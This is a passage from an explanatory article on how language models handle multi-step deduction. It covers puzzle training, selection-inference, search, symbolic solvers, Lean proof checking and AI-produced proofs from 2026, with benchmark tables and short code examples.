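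Other studies also found that much of the skill gained in training does not transfer to other tasks. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model scored about 97% on a logic test after training on logic data, while training on other subjects mostly left it at around 30%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) trained models on Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. The models scored 94% to 99% on that puzzle. Training on a different puzzle collection raised scores on house puzzles to only about 35%.

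Training on a wider variety of problems seems to help. Zeng and colleagues kept 50 of their 400 problem generators for testing and found that training on more of the others consistently improved results on those 50.

The same training can also carry over to larger puzzles. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) reports scores for a 3-billion-parameter model on Knights and Knaves, where the largest size never appeared in training:

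| Characters in the puzzle | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 19.5 | 53.0 |
| 4–5 | 6.5 | 40.0 |
| 6–8 (not in training) | 0.7 | 18.0 |

Accuracy still falls with size, but from a much higher level.

All of this depends on the programs that make and check the puzzles. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) used Enigmata's puzzles and had to repair the collection first. Its crosswords contained made-up filler letters, and the generators for four kinds of sliding puzzle did not compute from the board whether the puzzle could be solved. Faults like these can cause training to penalize correct answers.

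### Choosing premises separately, and going back

A program can also change how an existing model works through a problem, without any training. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, found that language models did fairly well on single inferences but struggled to chain them together. They therefore split each step in two. In the question about Fae the cat, the model would first select "Fae is a cat" and "Every cat is a carnivore", and in a separate call it would infer "Fae is a carnivore". The program adds this conclusion to the context and repeats the process. On ten logic tasks, this more than doubled the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model.

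*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) built on the method by restricting the selection model to statements already in the context. This rules out one of the errors in the failed proof about Alex, where text-davinci-002 ran out of rules and made one up. The earlier wrong turn, from "Alex is a dumpus" to "Alex is a vumpus", would still be possible because the context contains the rule for that step.

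Recovering from a wrong step requires a record of the options not taken. A search program that reached "Alex is a dumpus" would store both available conclusions, that Alex is a vumpus and that Alex is not hot. If it tried the first and got to "Alex is a numpus", where no rules remain, it would go back and try the second, which answers the question.

On PrOntoQA this search takes little computation because every side option ends immediately. But if each step offers two options that both lead onwards, there are 32 paths after five steps and about a million after 20. The program must then decide which paths to drop. The model's own confidence can be an unreliable basis for that decision. For example, text-davinci-002 gave a wrong proof about Polly a higher score than the right one.

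Reasoning models can search within their chain of thought. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on puzzles weakened this habit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of grid puzzle, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems. A classifier labelled each passage of the model's reasoning by type, such as computing, checking, hypothesising or backtracking.

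| On the mathematics problems | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken run of working and checking (passages) | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| Hypotheses per answer | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Backtracks per answer | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts (%) | 23.0 | 29.0 |

The model solved more problems while exploring less. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that it had become better at recognising a good approach, so following it through worked better than trying alternatives. When they added a reward for correct answers reached in an unusual way, the model resumed some of its hypothesising and backtracking, and the share of problems it solved rose to 36%. That is only seven more problems, so chance could explain some of the difference.

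### Writing the clues as code

The next remedy gives the search to a solver, a program that backtracks without losing its place. The model only has to translate the problem. In the three-house puzzle from ZebraLogic, each name, drink and hobby becomes a variable whose value is a house number. The clues "Eric drinks milk" and "The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker" then become two lines of Python:

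```python
problem.addConstraint(lambda eric, milk: eric == milk, ("Eric", "milk"))
problem.addConstraint(lambda cook, milk: cook == milk - 1, ("cooking", "milk"))
```

The first line requires Eric and the milk to have the same house number. The second requires the cook's number to be one lower than the milk drinker's. Further lines give the other clues and state that no two people, drinks or hobbies share a house. The solver then searches for numbers that satisfy every line.

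*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, by He and Wang, reported in December 2025 that this method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ZebraLogic from 28.2% to 71.7%:

| GPT-4o, accuracy (%) | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 77.9 | 8.9 | 28.2 |
| Prolog, no worked example | 64.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 |
| Prolog, one worked example | 96.8 | 44.0 | 58.8 |
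| Python, no worked example | 69.7 | 26.5 | 38.1 |
| Python, one worked example | 96.4 | 62.1 | 71.7 |

The starting figure comes from GPT-4o answers that were already public, and it is slightly below the 31.7% that Lin and colleagues reported. Writing Python accounts for about 10 points of the rise, and the worked example accounts for the other 34. The example copied each clue into the program as a comment, with its translation into code underneath. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write a program that followed its own deductions and skipped steps, which left less work to the solver and gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

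The method also helped a much weaker model. CodeLlama-13B, using Python and a worked example, solved 35.2% of the puzzles, more than GPT-4o solved by reasoning alone.

Large puzzles remained hard. With Python, GPT-4o solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes but only 12.5% of those with six of each. Some of these failures may come from how the programs search for a solution rather than from how the clues were translated. The Prolog scores are strong evidence of this because they drop abruptly. GPT-4o solved at least 65% of the puzzles at every size with up to about 8 million possible grids, but none at any size with more than 190 million. A program that tries grids one after another and runs out of time would produce such a clean cut-off, whereas a mistranslated clue would not.

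### Using the solver's result to find mistakes

Skaisgiris and colleagues paired their models with a solver designed for this kind of one-to-one matching and sent its results back to the models. A correct house puzzle has exactly one solution, so the translation is too strict if the solver finds none and too loose if it finds several. In either case, the model has to revise its translation of at least one clue.

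A missed negation can go undetected even when the solver makes no mistakes. Suppose a model translates "directly to the left" in the three-house puzzle as "somewhere to the left". The puzzle then has three solutions, and the solver reports a problem. But if the model instead drops the "not" from "Arnold does not live in house 1", the puzzle has exactly one solution, with Arnold and Peter in each other's houses, and it passes the check.

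These are the results for Qwen3-30B-Instruct:

| Accuracy (%) | ZebraLogic | ZebraExtreme (seven or eight houses) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70.9 | 0.5 |
| With solver | 92.7 | 43.75 |
| With solver and feedback | 95.0 | 46.75 |

The 4,096-token limit explains part of the gain on ZebraLogic. The gain was much larger on ZebraExtreme, where the limit was higher. gpt-oss-20b had the best result there, solving none of the puzzles alone and 84.75% of them with the solver and feedback.

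Translation errors add up in the same way as reasoning errors, but over fewer steps. A ZebraLogic puzzle has about ten clues, so a model that translates each one correctly 99% of the time would get all of them right in about 90% of puzzles. Devstral Small 2, the best translator on ZebraLogic, reached 97.9% per puzzle, or about 99.8% per clue. Reasoning through the same puzzle directly may take many more steps than there are clues, especially if it involves backtracking.

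### When a solver stops helping

Strong models no longer need a solver's help on older tests of deduction. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) gave each model one attempt at every problem, either reasoning its way to an answer or translating the problem for a solver. If the solver could not read the translation, the answer was a random guess.

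| Accuracy (%) | ProofWriter, reasoning | ProofWriter, solver | Ordering puzzles, reasoning | Ordering puzzles, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43 | 98.66 | 100.00 | 99.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40 | 98.66 | 99.67 | 98.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.87 | 98.61 | 100.00 | 99.33 |
| GPT-5 | 98.60 | 98.66 | 100.00 | 99.56 |

All four models scored 100% on five-hop PrOntoQA questions with either method. GPT-5 scored 98.6% on the depth-5 part of ProofWriter, which also makes it more likely that a scoring fault caused the 0% that Ikramullah and colleagues reported for it at depth four.

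The solver also helped on longer problems. Wang and colleagues generated new problems requiring up to 17 steps. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to five steps with both the solver method and chain of thought. Beyond that, the solver method was more accurate, by 5 points at 6 to 9 steps, 8 points at 10 to 13 and 14 points at 14 to 17. At the greatest depth, it kept 76.7% of its accuracy on the shortest problems, while chain of thought kept 62.2%.

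The difference also grew with the number of negations. From the fifth of problems with the fewest negations to the fifth with the most, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 78.9% with chain of thought, but only from 87.0% to 86.3% with the solver. The problems with more negations may also have been harder in other ways. Because the researchers discarded problems on which a language model's answer disagreed with the solver's, the set probably leaves out some of the hardest ones.

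### Mistranslation

The solver method also lost accuracy on deep problems, although a solver can easily handle a 17-step deduction. Wang and colleagues trace the loss to translation. In longer problems, models had more trouble defining predicates and using them consistently. For example, if a model writes one rule with the predicate Furry and a later one with HasFur, the solver treats the predicates as unrelated. It then can't connect the two rules, and it correctly reports that the conclusion doesn't follow from what it was given.

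The errors change with the size of the model. Small models often wrote formulas that the solver could not read, while larger ones wrote readable formulas with the wrong meaning. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 kept trying to solve the problem in words, even though they were prompted only to translate it.

Everyday language makes translation harder still because it leaves out much of the background that readers supply without noticing, and a solver has only what is in the program. He and Wang also tested GPT-4o on EntailmentBank, which requires chains of inference between ordinary statements about science. The model scored 81.8% with chain of thought and 27.4% when it had to write Prolog.

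Templates and puzzles avoid most of this difficulty. *Logic-of-Thought* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on a range of puzzles when the model used hand-written examples to write both the rules and the starting position as a logic program, though it occasionally mistranslated the position. A high score with a solver is therefore good evidence about problems with clear rules, but weak evidence about arguments in ordinary prose.

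### Checking each step

A proof checker decides whether each step is allowed, but the model still has to find the proof. LogicGuide, the system in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), applied this check as the model wrote. The model first stated its interpretation of each sentence in formal terms. When it then called the guide to make an inference, it could write only conclusions that followed from those statements. Training models on reasoning produced this way also improved their reasoning without the guide.

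This removes invalid steps but not misleading ones such as "Fae is a mammal". According to the paper, models can still fail at planning when all their deductions are correct.

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. Modus ponens looks like this:

```lean
example (p q : Prop) (rule : p → q) (fact : p) : q := rule fact
```

The part before ":=" states the theorem that q follows from the fact p and a rule that p implies q. The part after it is the proof, which applies the rule to the fact. If the proof were only "fact", Lean would reject it because "fact" proves p, not q.

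Lean's core program, the kernel, either accepts or rejects a proof, so a reader doesn't need to trust the model that wrote it. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Solver translation has the same weak point, but with Lean there is less to check, because the kernel checks the proof and only the statement has to be compared with the problem.

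A checker can also stop errors from building up. Suppose a model gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right 90% of the time. Without checks, its chance of a flawless proof is about 10⁻⁴⁶. If it can test each step and retry the ones that fail, it needs about 1,100 attempts in total. This calculation assumes that the model already knows which steps the proof needs. A checker helps find those steps only by ruling out false routes.

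### Long proofs in 2026

In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the best-known open problems in mathematics asks whether solutions of these equations always stay smooth or can "blow up", with the fluid's speed becoming infinite in a small region. According to Smithsonian magazine, the agents found a case of blow-up in which a vortex spirals inward and stretches out. The agents worked as a group and ran on a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and the company verified their work in Lean.

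OpenAI then published a write-up, a paper and the Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that the published result was narrower than the announcement suggested, and OpenAI said it would not claim the million-dollar prize for the problem. Even with a Lean version, readers have to check for themselves whether the theorem matches the prize problem.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents other results from the same summer, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory. The proofs run to 249 pages. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the release lists twelve main theorems in Lean, so readers can check the translation into Lean by reading twelve statements instead of the full proofs.

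These proofs are strong evidence that AI systems can now plan and carry out very long inferences. Lean would have accepted valid but useless steps, so it cannot have supplied the plan. In 2022, text-davinci-002 went the wrong way in proofs with two options at each step. A proof in group theory or fluid dynamics offers far more possible next steps, and nobody had published a plan for the agents to remember.

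The proofs are much weaker evidence of how often a single answer is right. A published proof shows that at least one attempt succeeded, but a system with a reliable checker can fail many times before it succeeds. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts would produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved another famous problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computation. Determining how reliable a model is on one try requires this kind of measurement, which counts failures as well as successes.

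A person who asks a model an ordinary question usually gets one prose answer, without a formal statement or a checker to reject bad steps. The single-attempt test by Wang and colleagues is closer to that situation. In that test, accuracy with chain of thought held steady up to five steps and then declined.
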